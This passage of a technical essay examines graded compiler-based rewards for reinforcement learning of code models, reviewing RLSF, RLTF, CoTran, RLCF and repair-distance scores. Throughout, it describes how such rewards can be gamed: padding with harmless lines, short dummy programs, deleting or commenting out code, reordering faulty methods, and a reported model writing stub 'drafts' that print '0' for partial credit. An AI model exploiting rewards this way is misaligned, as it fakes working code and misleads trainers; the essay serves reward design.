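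Other parsers report too few errors. Python's standard parser normally stops at the first syntax error, so any 60-line program that doesn't parse scores 59/60. Sixty lines of random characters get the same 0.98 as a program that is missing one colon. Two such programs can score differently only if their lengths differ. In a group with four failing programs of 20 lines and four of 40, the scores are 0.95 and 0.975, and GRPO gives the shorter programs an advantage of −1 and the longer ones +1.

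A repair can even lower the score. `javac` normally checks types only after the whole program has passed the grammar check. If a 60-line program has a missing semicolon and type errors on twenty other lines, `javac` reports only the missing semicolon, for a score of 0.98. After the model adds the semicolon, `javac` reports the type errors and the score falls to 0.67.

### A bonus for compiling

The line share can also make compiling seem almost unimportant. Suppose a group contains one 60-line program that compiles, six with one faulty line each and one with twenty. The table shows the advantages GRPO would assign under three rewards:

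| Program | Binary compile reward | Line share | Line share, plus 1 for compiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| compiles | 2.65 | 0.51 | 2.54 |
| one faulty line | −0.38 | 0.35 | −0.24 |
| twenty faulty lines | −0.38 | −2.64 | −1.10 |

If the reward is only the share of error-free lines, a program that almost compiles earns nearly as much as one that does. Adding a bonus of 1 for compiling fixes this, while still ranking failed programs by their share of error-free lines.

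But the bonus is a compile reward, so it brings back the incentive to write short programs. If each line has a 98% chance of being error-free, five-line programs average 0.98 + 0.90 = 1.88 and fifty-line programs average 0.98 + 0.36 = 1.34. The line share adds 0.98 to both averages, so the gap of 0.54 is the same as under a reward of 1 for compiling and 0 for failing, and a larger bonus would widen it.

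The bonus also does not prevent padding in groups where nothing compiles, which is where the line share matters most. No program in these groups receives the bonus, whatever its size, so the line share alone determines which programs the update favours.

A model may pursue partial credit even when a full solution earns five times as much. *Agnostics* (2025) describes training Qwen 3 4B to solve programming-competition problems in the language Lua. A program earned 1 for passing every test and 0.2 for running without an error but giving a wrong answer, so the partial credit was for running rather than for error-free lines. During training, the average reward from partial credit rose faster than the average from full solutions. The model often called its answer a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem, for example by printing only "0". The models trained this way scored lower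 on Lua problems than a comparison model from the same project.

### Ignoring comments and limiting length

A trainer can leave blank lines and comments out of both $N$ and $E$. This prevents the easiest form of padding, which models do use. *Planning with Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2023) describes a system that searches for high-scoring programs as a model writes them, without training the model. When its score included a simple bonus for each comment, the search produced repeated, meaningless comments. The remedy was a term that favoured shorter code. Dai and colleagues instead labelled comments as neutral, so comments earned nothing.

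Harmless code is harder to exclude. In Java, a line inside a method can consist of a single semicolon, a valid statement that does nothing. A rule could exclude such lines too, but it could not catch every unused variable, repeated assignment or pointless print statement. The Dafny postcondition `500 <= 5000` was also real code, but it specified nothing about the program.

The trainer could instead divide $E$ by a fixed length, such as the 50 lines of a reference solution, which makes the score $1 - E/50$. A five-line program with one error then scores 0.98, and padding it doesn't raise the score. This removes the incentive to pad that comes from dividing by the program's own length, but it again favors shorter programs. If each line has a 98% chance of being correct, five-line programs average 0.998 and fifty-line programs average 0.98.

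The trainer could also add a length guard, a penalty for programs outside an acceptable length range. *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026) uses one in training a model to write code skeletons, or program outlines. A skeleton earns up to 1 for matching a reference and loses 1 for a syntax error and 3 for being trivially short. The penalty for shortness is larger because the designers considered it the more severe failure. CoTran, a code translator discussed in the next section, also has a length guard.

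A minimum length works poorly with the share of error-free lines, though, because a model can meet the minimum and raise its score by padding the program with harmless lines. A maximum would limit the padding, but a 60-line maximum would still allow a five-line stub followed by 55 harmless lines. To tell that program from a real answer, the trainer needs tests or a comparison with a reference solution.

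### Putting marks on particular lines

Scoring a program by its share of error-free lines uses the compiler's line numbers only to count faulty lines, so GRPO still gives every token in the program the same advantage. A trainer can also use the errors' locations by giving tokens on faulty lines a lower reward than other tokens. Both methods use the same diagnostics, but evidence that lowering the reward on faulty lines helps isn't evidence that a single score for the whole program does.

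Jha, Jana and colleagues (2024), in *RLSF*, tested line marks on a task with a convenient structure. Their dataset contains C++ solutions to problems from Codeforces, averaging 14.7 lines, and crowd workers had described each line in ordinary English. The model receives this description, called pseudo-code, and has to write the C++. The compiler g++ then identifies the lines with errors, and each token receives

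$$\begin{cases} 0 & \text{on a line with an error} \\ 1 + r & \text{on any other line} \end{cases}$$

where $r$ is the share of tests that the program passes, or 0 if it doesn't compile. Clean lines therefore earn 1 per token in a failing program and up to 2 in a working one. The token that ends the program receives $1 + r$ if the program compiles and 0 otherwise.

Jha and colleagues started with three small models and fine-tuned them on 14,548 examples. They then trained one version of each with a Boolean reward, 1 for compiling and 0 for failing, and another with *RLSF*, using PPO for the latter. In the table, the first figure is the compile rate and the second is the percentage of programs that passed every test:

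| Model | Fine-tuning only | Boolean compile reward | *RLSF* |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma, 2 billion parameters | 11.31 / 9.00 | 54.89 / 12.77 | 63.95 / 28.80 |
| Stable Code, 2.7 billion | 12.04 / 9.96 | 48.43 / 9.22 | 54.27 / 16.09 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | 2.19 / 1.63 | 19.97 / 3.88 | 38.92 / 14.51 |

The paper's headline result is a 52.64-point gain in CodeGemma's compile rate over fine-tuning alone. The Boolean reward, which uses no line marks, gained 43.58 points, so *RLSF* beat it by 9.06. For the other two models, *RLSF* beat the Boolean reward by 5.84 and 18.95 points.

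Even these smaller gains may not come from the marks. The Boolean reward depended only on compiling, while *RLSF* also rewarded passing tests. That difference could explain much of the improvement in correctness, and perhaps some of the improvement in compiling, since a program must compile before it can pass any tests. *RLSF* lacks a comparison with a version that gives every token the same reward, based on both compiling and tests.

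The Boolean results are also evidence about compile-only rewards. Stable Code's compile rate quadrupled, but the share of all its programs that passed every test fell slightly. Among programs that compiled, the share that passed fell from 83% before reinforcement learning to 19% afterwards. The programs that newly compiled may have been answers to harder problems, which could explain some of that drop.

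Jha and colleagues ran cleaner comparisons outside programming. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. An algebra program checked the models' steps, and training used its result either as a single yes/no reward or as marks on individual tokens. Llama 2 solved 1% of the test games after training with the single reward and 26% after training with marks. When Mistral 7B had to predict the product of a chemical reaction, its exact-match rate was 10.4% with a single reward and 21.3% with marks. These results suggest that showing a model where its errors are can help a great deal, but the outputs were much shorter than most programs, and neither checker was a compiler, where one mistake can trigger several error messages.

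The *RLSF* formula can also reward padding a program with extra lines. PPO normally adds up the rewards that follow each token, perhaps with a discount for later ones. With no discount and ten tokens per line, a correct five-line program would receive a total reward of about 100, while a 60-line program with one faulty line would receive 590. The pseudo-code may have prevented this by describing the program line by line. Jha and colleagues don't report how long the programs were.

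### Penalties and learned scores

*RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) penalizes errors instead of rewarding error-free lines. When a Python program crashes or fails to parse, the method usually applies a penalty of −0.3 to the line named in the error message. For a few errors, such as timeouts, it penalizes the whole program. It ignores bad indentation and unclosed triple quotes, because the reported line is a poor guide to their cause. This part of the reward gives no direct incentive to pad a program, because extra error-free lines don't increase it.

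Adding the line penalties to CodeRL's scores for whole programs produced only a small gain. The first-attempt pass rate on APPS rose from 1.37% to 1.41%, or two more problems out of 5,000, and the pass rate with 1,000 attempts per problem rose from 18.31% to 19.32%. Varying the penalty between −0.1 and −0.5 hardly changed the first-attempt rate, which stayed between 1.36% and 1.40%.

Scoring individual lines depends on the compiler reporting each error on the line that caused it. If a programmer forgets to declare a variable, the compiler reports errors where the program uses it, and the missing declaration has no tokens to penalise. If the exam-marks program stores marks as text, the compiler may accept that line and reject the arithmetic. Penalising the arithmetic could then teach the model to avoid it rather than make the right repair, which is to store the marks as numbers.

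A learned score can take account of more than compiler errors. Dai and colleagues trained theirs by cutting programs off after a chosen line and having the policy complete each fragment up to 20 times. They labelled a fragment as good if any completion passed all the tests. Adding the resulting line scores to a pass/fail test reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass rate on LiveCodeBench from 27.5% to 28.5%. It reached 30.1% when they also used the scoring model as the starting point for PPO's value network. In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead made training data for line scores by having a stronger model alter lines or blocks of code and labelling the results by execution. They report better results on complex tasks than with an outcome-only reward. Both methods need programs that a trainer can run, so they lose some of the savings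 in compute and effort that make compiler feedback attractive.

Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, combined several signals at the token level. A grammar checker, a linter such as Pylint, and data-flow similarity each had a weight of 0.1, and tests had a weight of 0.7. The pass rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MBPP rose from 46.0% to 65.3%. They didn't remove the signals one at a time, so the tests may account for most of the gain. They also list length bias in the rewards as a problem for future work.

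### Evidence for the line share itself

No published experiment seems to use the share of error-free lines as a training reward. Masud and colleagues don't mention one in the code-generation part of their survey. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) proposes a related reward for models that edit code in steps, based on reducing the number of diagnostics. This reward isn't divided by program length, so adding harmless lines wouldn't increase it, but deleting the faulty code still would.

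The closest tested reward is the Pylint score that Ouyang and colleagues used. By default, according to Pylint's *Standard Checkers*, the score is

$$10 - 10 \times \frac{5 \times \text{errors} + \text{warnings} + \text{style messages}}{\text{statements}}$$

with a minimum of 0, where style messages include suggestions for restructuring the code. Like the line share, this divides problems by length, so it is open to padding. A program with five statements and one error scores 0. With fifteen more statements that trigger no messages, it scores 7.5. Pylint does make padding somewhat harder, because it also reports unused variables and unreachable code.

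Ouyang and colleagues divided the score by 10 and used it as the whole reward. This improved results on HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench for three of their four models. The fourth, Qwen2.5-Coder, rose from 82.5% to 86.2% on MBPP but fell from 88.4% to 85.4% on HumanEval. Training with this reward took about as long as with a syntax check, while running tests roughly doubled the time for the two models that generate one token at a time.

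These results are encouraging for graded rewards that don't require tests, but they provide little evidence about ranking programs that fail to compile, because Ouyang and colleagues computed the Pylint score only for code that Python could parse. A missing colon and random characters still received the same reward. They also found that the two token-by-token models produced longer outputs under the richer rewards. Those outputs included reasoning as well as code, so the extra length could be padding or more thinking.

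## Scoring a program by the position of its first error

Cascading errors can distort the share of error-free lines, but a reward based only on the position of the first error avoids that problem. Jana, Jha and colleagues (2023) used such a reward in *CoTran* to train a model that translates whole programs between Java and Python. They reasoned that an error near the end of a program usually causes fewer cascading errors, so the program is closer to compiling.

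### CoTran's reward

Suppose the model writes a translation of $n$ tokens. If it fails to compile, let $f$ be the position of the token where the compiler finds the first error. The score is

$$s = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if the translation compiles} \\[4pt] \dfrac{f}{n+1} & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

A 100-token translation scores 90/101, or 0.89, if it fails at token 90, and 0.10 if it fails at token 10. A failing program always scores below 1, so before any adjustment for length, a program that compiles scores at least one point more than one that fails. Jana and colleagues used `javac` to check translations into Java and Pylint for translations into Python.

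This score alone has the same weakness as a compile reward. Jana and colleagues foresaw that the model could write a dummy such as a "Hello World" program, which only prints a greeting, and collect the full 2 points. They therefore multiplied the score by a length guard, which compares $n$ with the length $m$ of a reference translation:

$$R = s \times \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n - m}{m/4}\right)^2\right)$$

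The guard is a Gaussian, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of a quarter of the reference length. It equals 1 when the two lengths match and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With a 100-token reference, it works out like this:

| Translation | Score | Length guard | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, compiles | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 tokens, fails at token 90 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 75 tokens, compiles | 2 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
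| 50 tokens, compiles | 2 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 20 tokens, compiles | 2 | 0.006 | 0.012 |

Without the guard, the 20-token dummy beats the near miss by 2 to 0.89. With the guard, it gets almost nothing.

Multiplying works here because no score is negative. If failing programs scored −1, as in many compile rewards, the guard would shrink the penalty for a failing program of the wrong length, and the model could avoid most of the penalty by stopping early.

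### What the length guard leaves open

Even with the guard, a model can gain by leaving out part of the program. A translation of 69 tokens that compiles gets 0.93, more than the near miss, with almost a third of the program missing. On average, though, the remaining incentive is small. If each line is again 98% reliable and the position of the first error is measured in lines, the average reward without the guard is 1.86 for five-line programs and 0.99 for fifty-line programs. With the guard and a 50-line reference, the five-line average falls to 0.003, and the average reward is highest at about 48 lines.

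But the guard measures only length. A fifty-line program in which every line prints a fixed message compiles, matches the reference length and earns the full 2 points.

The guard also penalises correct programs that are shorter than the reference. A correct translation half as long as the reference gets 0.27, slightly less than a full-length translation whose first error is at token 28. This penalty matters less in translation than in other tasks, because the source program determines most of what the output must contain. Correct answers to the exam-marks prompt might be 20 lines long or 60, and a trainer without a reference solution would have no length on which to centre the curve.

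### How much the reward added

Jana and colleagues built CoTran from a version of CodeT5 with about 220 million parameters and tested it on 1,746 programs. They counted a translation as working if it gave the same results as the source program on human-written tests. In Python-to-Java translation, CoTran's output compiled 17.36 percentage points more often than that of PPOCoder, Shojaee and colleagues' system, which rewards the compiler verdict and similarity to a reference. The *CoTran* paper presents this as evidence that its detailed compiler feedback is much more effective than a yes/no answer.

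However, the two systems differ in much more than their compiler feedback. The paper's own results make it possible to split the 17.36 points into steps:

| System, Python to Java | Compiles | Works |
|---|---|---|
| PPOCoder | 59.62% | 37.11% |
| CodeT5 with ordinary fine-tuning | 68.84% | 33.79% |
| with a new tokenizer | 73.63% | 40.41% |
| with the first-error reward | 74.80% | 42.78% |
| alternating with ordinary fine-tuning | 75.77% | 45.93% |
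| with feedback from tests (full CoTran) | 76.98% | 48.68% |

The new tokenizer keeps each keyword and operator whole when it splits code into tokens. The test feedback comes from translating Java programs into Python and back, then running automatically generated tests on the result.

More than half of the 17.36 points comes from the first step. PPOCoder also starts from CodeT5, but its translations compiled less often than those of CodeT5 with ordinary fine-tuning. The first-error reward accounts for 1.17 points, or about 20 programs.

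Even those 20 programs may be due to chance. Jana and colleagues also tried adding the compiler's score to the loss in ordinary fine-tuning. They note that the score can't be differentiated, so it doesn't affect the optimisation there. These runs were in effect more fine-tuning without compiler feedback. With three different weights on the score, the compile rates were 73.57%, 74.26% and 74.89%. The last is slightly above the 74.80% from reinforcement learning.

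The gain in working translations is more convincing. Reinforcement learning with the first-error reward reached 42.78%, while the three runs with inert feedback stayed between 39.95% and 40.64%. The share of compiling translations that worked rose from 55% to 57%, whereas it fell when Jain and colleagues trained CodeGen on a compile-only reward. There is therefore no sign that CoTran raised its compile rate by producing programs that do less.

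The length guard may explain this, but so may the KL penalty that Jana and colleagues used, or the task itself. They didn't train a model without the guard, or one that replaced the first-error score with a pass/fail reward and kept everything else the same. So the experiment can't show that the position of the first error is a better signal than the compiler's pass/fail result.

The reward moved the first error later in translations from Python to Java. Jana and colleagues measured the error's average position as a percentage of the program's length, and it rose from 92.16 to 96.91. The runs with inert feedback scored between 90.66 and 93.94, so chance is a less likely explanation here. But the number of programs that compiled barely rose, and CodeT5 with its original tokenizer had already scored 98.02. In translations from Java to Python, the first error moved slightly earlier, from 92.07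 to 91.58, although the share of working translations rose from 44.52% to 47.02%.

A model can score well on compilation rate and first-error position even when few of its translations work. CodeBERT, after ordinary fine-tuning on the same pairs of programs, produced Java that compiled 96.79% of the time, and its first-error position of 99.51 was the best of any system. Yet only 0.74% of its translations worked, or about 13 of the 1,746. CodeBERT had no reinforcement learning, so a compile reward did not cause this result, but a trainer who looked only at compilation and error position would have chosen it as the best model. By contrast, only 24.97% of GPT-3.5's translations compiled and its first-error position was 30.86, but 87% of those that compiled also worked.

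### Does a late first error mean a better program?

If a program's mistakes are at random places, the first one tends to come later when there are fewer of them. With $m$ mistakes, the first is on average $1/(m+1)$ of the way through the program. That is halfway for one mistake, a third of the way for two and about 5% of the way for twenty.

Individual programs vary a great deal around these averages. A program with one mistake has a 1 in 3 chance of scoring below a program of the same length with two mistakes, but only a 1 in 21 chance of scoring below one with twenty. The position of the first error can therefore be used to distinguish programs with few mistakes from programs with many fairly reliably, but it is a poor way to rank programs that all have only a few.

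Scoring by the position of the first error also has an advantage over scoring by the share of error-free lines when the parser stops at the first error, as Python's normally does. Such a parser reports at most one error, so many lines of random characters would have a high share of error-free lines, but their first error comes almost immediately, so they score close to 0 by position.

This method penalizes small mistakes heavily when they occur near the top of a program. Suppose the exam-marks program has 60 lines of ten tokens each, and its only fault is a missing semicolon. It scores about 0.05 if the semicolon is missing from the end of line 3 and about 0.97 if it is missing from line 58, though the repair is the same. CoTran used PPO, but GRPO would magnify these differences. In a group of eight such programs, with the missing semicolons spaced evenly from top to bottom, the advantages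 would range from −1.53 to 1.53.

Missing imports, where a program uses part of a library without the line that loads it, are another small mistake that can cause an early error. In one example from *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini used the C++ number type `uint32_t` without including the file that defines it. Adding one line would fix the program, but the compiler reports an error where the type first appears, which may be near the top. Missing imports made up 56.6% of the C++ compilation errors in that study, but only 8.1% of the Java ones.

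Some early mistakes produce late errors. If a Java program lacks only its final brace, `javac` reports an error at the end of the file and the program scores almost 1, which is fair because adding one character fixes it. But if the model leaves an `if` block unclosed on line 5 of a program with a single method, `javac` may also report the error only at the end, so the program scores almost 1 despite the early mistake. Ahmed, Ledesma and Devanbu (2021), who built *SYNSHINE*, a tool for repairing beginners' Java, cite an estimate that 20–25% of novices' syntax errors involve badly nested blocks. They found that `javac` locates the faulty line quite well once the nesting is right, so their tool repairs the braces before using the compiler to locate other errors.

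Missing declarations have a similar effect, because the compiler reports an error only where the program uses the variable. Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) found in *SPoC* that the line number in the compiler's message differed from the line with the mistake 21.7% of the time. In tests of *MACER* (2020), another repair tool, when a program's errors were confined to one line, the compiler named that line in only about 80% of cases. A compiler often can't detect a mistake until later code conflicts with it, so these discrepancies tend to raise the score.

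As with the share of error-free lines, repairing a program can lower its score, because `javac` reports some errors only after others are fixed. Ahmed and colleagues show a beginner's program with syntax errors on lines 3 and 5. After someone fixes both, `javac` reports a new error on line 1, because the class name doesn't match the file name. A trainer can prevent that error by naming each file after its class, but fixing other errors can still reveal new ones earlier in the file. If the exam-marks program has a missing semicolon on line 58 and a type error on line 4, adding the semicolon lowers its score from 0.97 to about 0.07, because `javac` then reports the type error.

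A model could also raise its score by changing the order of its code. Java allows the methods of a class to appear in any order, so moving a faulty method to the bottom puts the first error later without fixing anything. The program's length stays the same, so the length guard has no effect. Nobody seems to have checked whether models learn to do this.

Jana and colleagues illustrate their reward with a Java program that reverses the digits of a number, cut off at different points. Their reward rises gradually as the program nears completion, while the compiler's pass/fail result stays the same over long stretches. But a truncated program usually has its first error where it stops, so the position score is close to 1 at almost every length, and nearly all of the gradual rise must come from the length guard. The illustration doesn't include the harder case of a complete program with a mistake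 in the middle.

Several of the same researchers later worked on *RLSF*, in which Jha and colleagues replaced the single score with separate rewards for tokens on faulty lines and tokens on error-free lines.

### Cutting the program at the first error

RLCF, the method by Jain and colleagues, uses the first error to decide which tokens to penalise, not to score the whole program. When a program fails to compile, the trainer discards everything after the first error and assigns a reward of −1 at that point.

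In one example, the model writes `sum += B[a[i]];` without having declared `B` or `a`, then continues for ten more lines. The trainer keeps the program only as far as `sum += B`, so the remaining lines have no effect on the update, whether they are right or wrong. Under CoTran's reward, by contrast, those lines would also receive the score given to the whole program.

Kulal and colleagues had used similar logic to speed up a search. Their system assembled C++ programs from several candidate versions of each line. When a program failed to compile, the system looked for the shortest opening section that would still fail with closing braces added, and it rejected every other program that began the same way. With very rare exceptions, no added code after such an opening can make the program compile. If the same holds for a program in training, the lines after that opening contain no information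 about why it failed.

RLCF gives an early typo and a late one the same reward, −1. But Jain and colleagues discount rewards by 1% per token, so a penalty of −1 at the cut counts as −0.90 ten tokens earlier and −0.37 a hundred tokens earlier. This concentrates the penalty on the code just before the error. It also mildly favours later errors, because a failure after 300 tokens counts as only −0.05 at the first token.

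The discount also shrinks rewards for success. A reward of 1 at the end of a 50-token program is discounted to 0.61 at the first token, compared with 0.05 for a 300-token program. By itself this would favour short programs, so RLCF relies on its discriminator, the network that compares each compiling answer with a reference solution, to keep short, useless answers from scoring well.

When the compiler reports an error later than the mistake that caused it, the cut works better than a penalty on a single line. Jain and colleagues describe a program that calls `append` on a variable whose type has no such method. The model may have chosen the wrong method, or it may have given the variable the wrong type many lines earlier. Either way, the mistake is at or before the call, so a penalty that extends backwards from the cut can reach it. In *RLTF*, Liu and colleagues usually apply their extra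 penalty only to the line named in the error message, which would miss the earlier declaration. However, RLCF's approach also penalizes correct code before the cut.

Jain and colleagues tested the effect of location by training CodeT5 with the full method and with a version that left failing programs whole and gave the reward at the end. The model trained without the cut made substantially more compilation errors per program during training. This comparison is better controlled than any in *CoTran* because both versions used the same compiler and discriminator, but it didn't measure whether the programs passed tests.

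Another of their experiments used the first error without reinforcement learning. The model continued ordinary training on Java solutions, and whenever one of its own programs failed to compile, the trainer made only the token at the error less likely. After fine-tuning on the test task, the results at one attempt were:

| Training | CodeT5: compiles / passes | CodeGen: compiles / passes |
|---|---|---|
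| more Java, no compiler feedback | 59.90% / 4.68% | 66.18% / 5.20% |
| more Java, with the error token penalised | 63.90% / 5.93% | 66.83% / 5.03% |
| RLCF | 62.68% / 6.32% | 71.82% / 5.08% |

With one attempt per problem, penalising a single token per failed program gave CodeT5 most of the improvement that RLCF did, but it made almost no difference for CodeGen. With 100 attempts, RLCF had a higher pass rate than the simpler method for both models (16.49% against 12.88% for CodeT5, and 13.40% against 12.88% for CodeGen). Jain and colleagues attribute the simpler method's weaker results to overfitting, meaning the models fitted the training programs too closely to do well on new ones.

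A compiler can also locate the first error before the model has finished writing. *Generative Compilation* (2026) describes a system that checks Rust code as a model writes it. In a replay of 961 faulty files, the system reported a problem a median of three lines after the first error that the ordinary compiler found in the finished file. It has to wait longer when a later definition could still make the code valid, which is also the main reason a partial program can look broken when it isn't. The model receives these reports as it writes, so it can restart from the middle of the file before one mistake leads to others.

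## Counting the edits needed for repair

The share of error-free lines and the position of the first error both depend on where the compiler reports trouble. Repair distance depends on how much work it would take to fix the program. It is the smallest number of edits that makes a failing program compile, where one edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. (Tokens here are the words and symbols of the programming language, such as `return` or `{`, which a language model may split differently.)

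Here is `absVal` again, without the opening brace at the end of line 2:

```java
public class Test {
    public static int absVal(int x)
        if (x < 0) {
            return -x;
        }
        return x;
    }
}
```

The method's body must start with an opening brace. Without it, `javac` may treat the `if` and the last `return` as stray code outside any method and report an error for each. But adding the brace repairs the program, so its repair distance is 1. A program missing three semicolons in unrelated places has a repair distance of 3, even if `javac` reports fewer diagnostics for it.

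A missing semicolon counts as one edit whether it belongs on line 3 or line 58. The score doesn't drop when a repair uncovers errors that `javac` hadn't reported yet, because the distance to a compiling program already included them. Each edit on the shortest route lowers that distance by exactly 1.

### Exact distances for syntax errors

For syntax errors, a parser can compute the distance exactly. *An error correcting parser for context free grammars* (Rajasekaran and Nicolae, 2014) summarises a method that Aho and Peterson published in 1972. The method adds error rules to the grammar, which is the list of rules for building valid programs. Where the grammar requires `{`, the error rules also accept a different token, no token at all, or a stray token next to the brace, and each of these counts as one edit. The parser then finds the way to parse the broken program that uses the fewest error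 rules, and that number is the repair distance.

The running time grows with the cube of the program's length, so a program twice as long takes about eight times as long to check. It also grows with the square of the grammar's size, which is a problem for a language with as many rules as Java. Myers later made the running time proportional to the grammar's size, and Rajasekaran and Nicolae slightly improved on the cubic growth with program length.

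*Syntax Repair as Language Intersection* (Considine, 2025) describes a tool that represents every token sequence within $d$ edits of the broken program, then keeps only the sequences that the grammar allows. The edit distance is the smallest $d$ for which any sequence remains. On a laptop's graphics processor, the tool handled about 90% of a set of Python errors in under a second each. That time includes listing and ranking the possible repairs, which a trainer who wanted only the distance could skip. But the programs had fewer than 80 tokens, and the human fixes took fewer than four edits. Only about a third of the 20,500 errors in the full collection met those limits, and a 60-line program might have 600 tokens.

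Diekmann and Tratt's parser can handle whole files, and it repaired 98.38% of 200,000 faulty Java files within half a second each, which is fast enough for training. It works through a file one error at a time, finding the repairs with the fewest edits for each, so the total can exceed the minimum for the whole file. The parser also uses only insertions and deletions, so replacing a token counts as two edits.

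Even an exact edit distance measures how far the code is from the nearest valid program, which may not be the one the programmer wanted. Considine compared this minimum with human fixes and found that about 54% used the minimum number of edits, 35% used one more and 11% used two more. These figures exclude fixes of four or more edits, so the share at the minimum may well be lower for errors in general.

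### Estimates from repair models and known fixes

A trainer can instead ask a model to repair the program and count the edits it makes. Any valid repair sets an upper limit on the number of edits needed, and extra attempts can only lower that limit. Phung, Cambronero and colleagues (2023) did this in *Generating High-Precision Feedback for Programming Syntax Errors using Large Language Models*, to help students rather than to train a model. They drew ten repairs from Codex, an early code model, and kept the valid one with the fewest token edits.

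Shirafuji, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5*, took 100 repairs per program from a fine-tuned CodeT5. They worked with beginners' Python programs, and a repair had to pass the tests as well as run. Their results make it possible to compare three estimates of the distance, here in characters:

| From the failing program to | Average distance |
|---|---|
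| the closest correct program among CodeT5's 100 | 6.84 |
| the student's own later solution | 11.34 |
| the closest correct program in the training data | 37.50 |

The average of 6.84 covers only the 91.95% of programs that CodeT5 repaired, and the others were probably harder. The students may also have changed code unrelated to the error. Still, the gap between 6.84 and 37.50 is too large for these factors to explain much of it.

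Measuring the distance to a known solution can overstate the repair needed, as the 37.50 shows. Comparing two texts requires very little computation, but the known solution may take a different approach. The training data had about 1,200 pairs of wrong and correct programs for each problem, and even the closest correct program was more than five times as far away as CodeT5's best repair. With a single reference solution, the estimate would usually be further off. If the reference `absVal` uses an `if` statement, the line `return Math.max(x, -x;` needs one parenthesis to work but is about a dozen edits away from the reference.

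Counting the edits in a model's repair also tends to overestimate the distance, because models change more than they need to. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) inserted small errors into 400 Python functions and asked leading models to fix them. One function needed only a one-line change, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that no test required. On average, the models' working repairs changed about 20 percentage points more of the code than reversing the inserted error would have. The excess fell to 13 points when the prompt asked the models to keep as much of the original code as possible. A trainer would therefore want several careful repairs of each failing program, which could easily take more compute than generating the program did.

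When researchers insert an error themselves, the number of tokens changed by undoing it is a much better estimate of the edits needed, though not a perfect one. In a later experiment by Zhu and colleagues, 8.5% of the correct repairs by their trained models changed fewer tokens than undoing the error would have. This estimate isn't available for a program that a model has just written, because nobody has a known fix for it.

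### Type and name errors

A grammar treats all variable names alike, and Considine's tool first replaces every name with the same placeholder. A program that uses `average` without declaring it is grammatical, so a parser gives it an edit distance of 0, even though `javac` rejects it.

*OrdinalFix* (2023) deals with this by attaching extra information, such as types, to each piece of code during a search for repairs, and checking that information at every step. The search takes longer than ordinary parsing even without these checks, and the checks add more cases to track separately. For example, two partial repairs may fit the same grammar rule, but the search can't treat them as interchangeable if only one declares `average`.

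The simplest alternative is to try every edit and run the compiler each time. A 600-token program with 88 kinds of token to choose from, the number Considine used for Python, has about 106,000 possible single edits and more than five billion pairs of edits. These counts exclude the many names that could fill each placeholder.

The exact method is therefore practical mainly for syntax errors, which capable models seldom make in popular languages. Their compilation errors are more likely to involve names, types and libraries, for which a trainer would need a rough estimate of the number of edits.

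### What the reward would favour

If the reward is the negative of the repair distance, a program that compiles gets 0, and one with six missing semicolons gets −6. The distance is measured to the nearest program that compiles, regardless of what that program does. In an example by Diekmann and Tratt, the faulty Java declaration `int x y;` has three repairs of one edit each. Inserting a comma declares both variables, inserting an equals sign sets `x` to the value of `y`, and deleting `y` drops it from the declaration. The program gets −1 whichever repair is chosen, so allowing deletion doesn't change the reward here.

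Deletion distorts the reward when a useful repair would take more edits. Suppose the exam-marks program keeps the marks in a list and calls `marks.fillBlanks();`, a method that doesn't exist. Writing a loop to fill in the blank entries might take 25 tokens, while deleting the statement takes six. Changing the call to `marks.clear();` replaces only one token, and the program then compiles but erases every mark. The program therefore gets −1, the same reward as if it were only missing a semicolon.

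The choice of edit unit can reduce the number of edits needed to delete code. If an edit is a whole line, removing a one-line statement counts as one edit, however much the statement did. If an edit is a character, four edits are enough to make almost any Java program compile. Putting `/*` at the start and `*/` at the end turns the whole file into a comment, and `javac` accepts a file with no code in it.

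An empty file compiles, so any program can be repaired by deleting all its tokens. The distance therefore never exceeds the number of tokens, and short nonsense always gets a small distance. Five random tokens get a reward of at least −5, while a 600-token answer that lacks six semicolons gets −6. If a group contains seven such answers and one piece of nonsense with a reward of −5, GRPO gives the nonsense an advantage of 2.65 and each real answer −0.38. The trainer could require a class with a particular name, but an empty class has only four tokens, so the limit would hardly change.

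Short programs also earn higher rewards on average. If each line has a 98% chance of being correct and each faulty line needs one edit, five-line programs average a reward of −0.1 and fifty-line programs average −1.

Dividing the distance by the program's length removes this advantage. With $d$ for the distance and $n$ for the number of tokens, the score becomes $1 - d/n$:

| Program | Tokens | Repair distance | Score |
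|---|---|---|---|
| full answer without six of its semicolons | 600 | 6 | 0.99 |
| random tokens | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| prints "Average: 0", lacks one semicolon | 50 | 1 | 0.98 |
| the same program with harmless padding | 200 | 1 | 0.995 |

The nonsense now gets the lowest score, but padding still raises a program's score, as it did with the share of error-free lines. The padded program scores higher than the full answer, although it does nothing useful and doesn't compile.

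Requiring the repaired program to pass tests changes the ranking much more. Suppose the shortest program that passes has 300 tokens. The full answer is still six edits away if the semicolons are its only fault. An empty file is 300 edits away, and the five random tokens are at least 295 away, since each edit adds at most one token. `marks.clear();` no longer counts as a repair. The `absVal` that returns −5 for 5 compiles, so its ordinary repair distance is 0, but its distance from passing the tests is 1.

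With this requirement, the trainer doesn't need to divide by length, so harmless padding mostly stops raising the reward. A model could still gain a little by filling its answer with brackets and semicolons that a solution would need anyway. The reward can also be unfair to a serious attempt. If a 600-token program takes the wrong approach throughout, making it work may take more than 300 edits, and then an empty file scores higher.

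This distance is also harder to compute. No grammar describes the set of programs that pass a given set of tests, so the trainer has to rely on a repair model or a known solution. If the trainer uses a repair model, they also have to decide how to score a program that the model can't fix. Either way, the trainer needs tests, which compiler feedback was supposed to make unnecessary.

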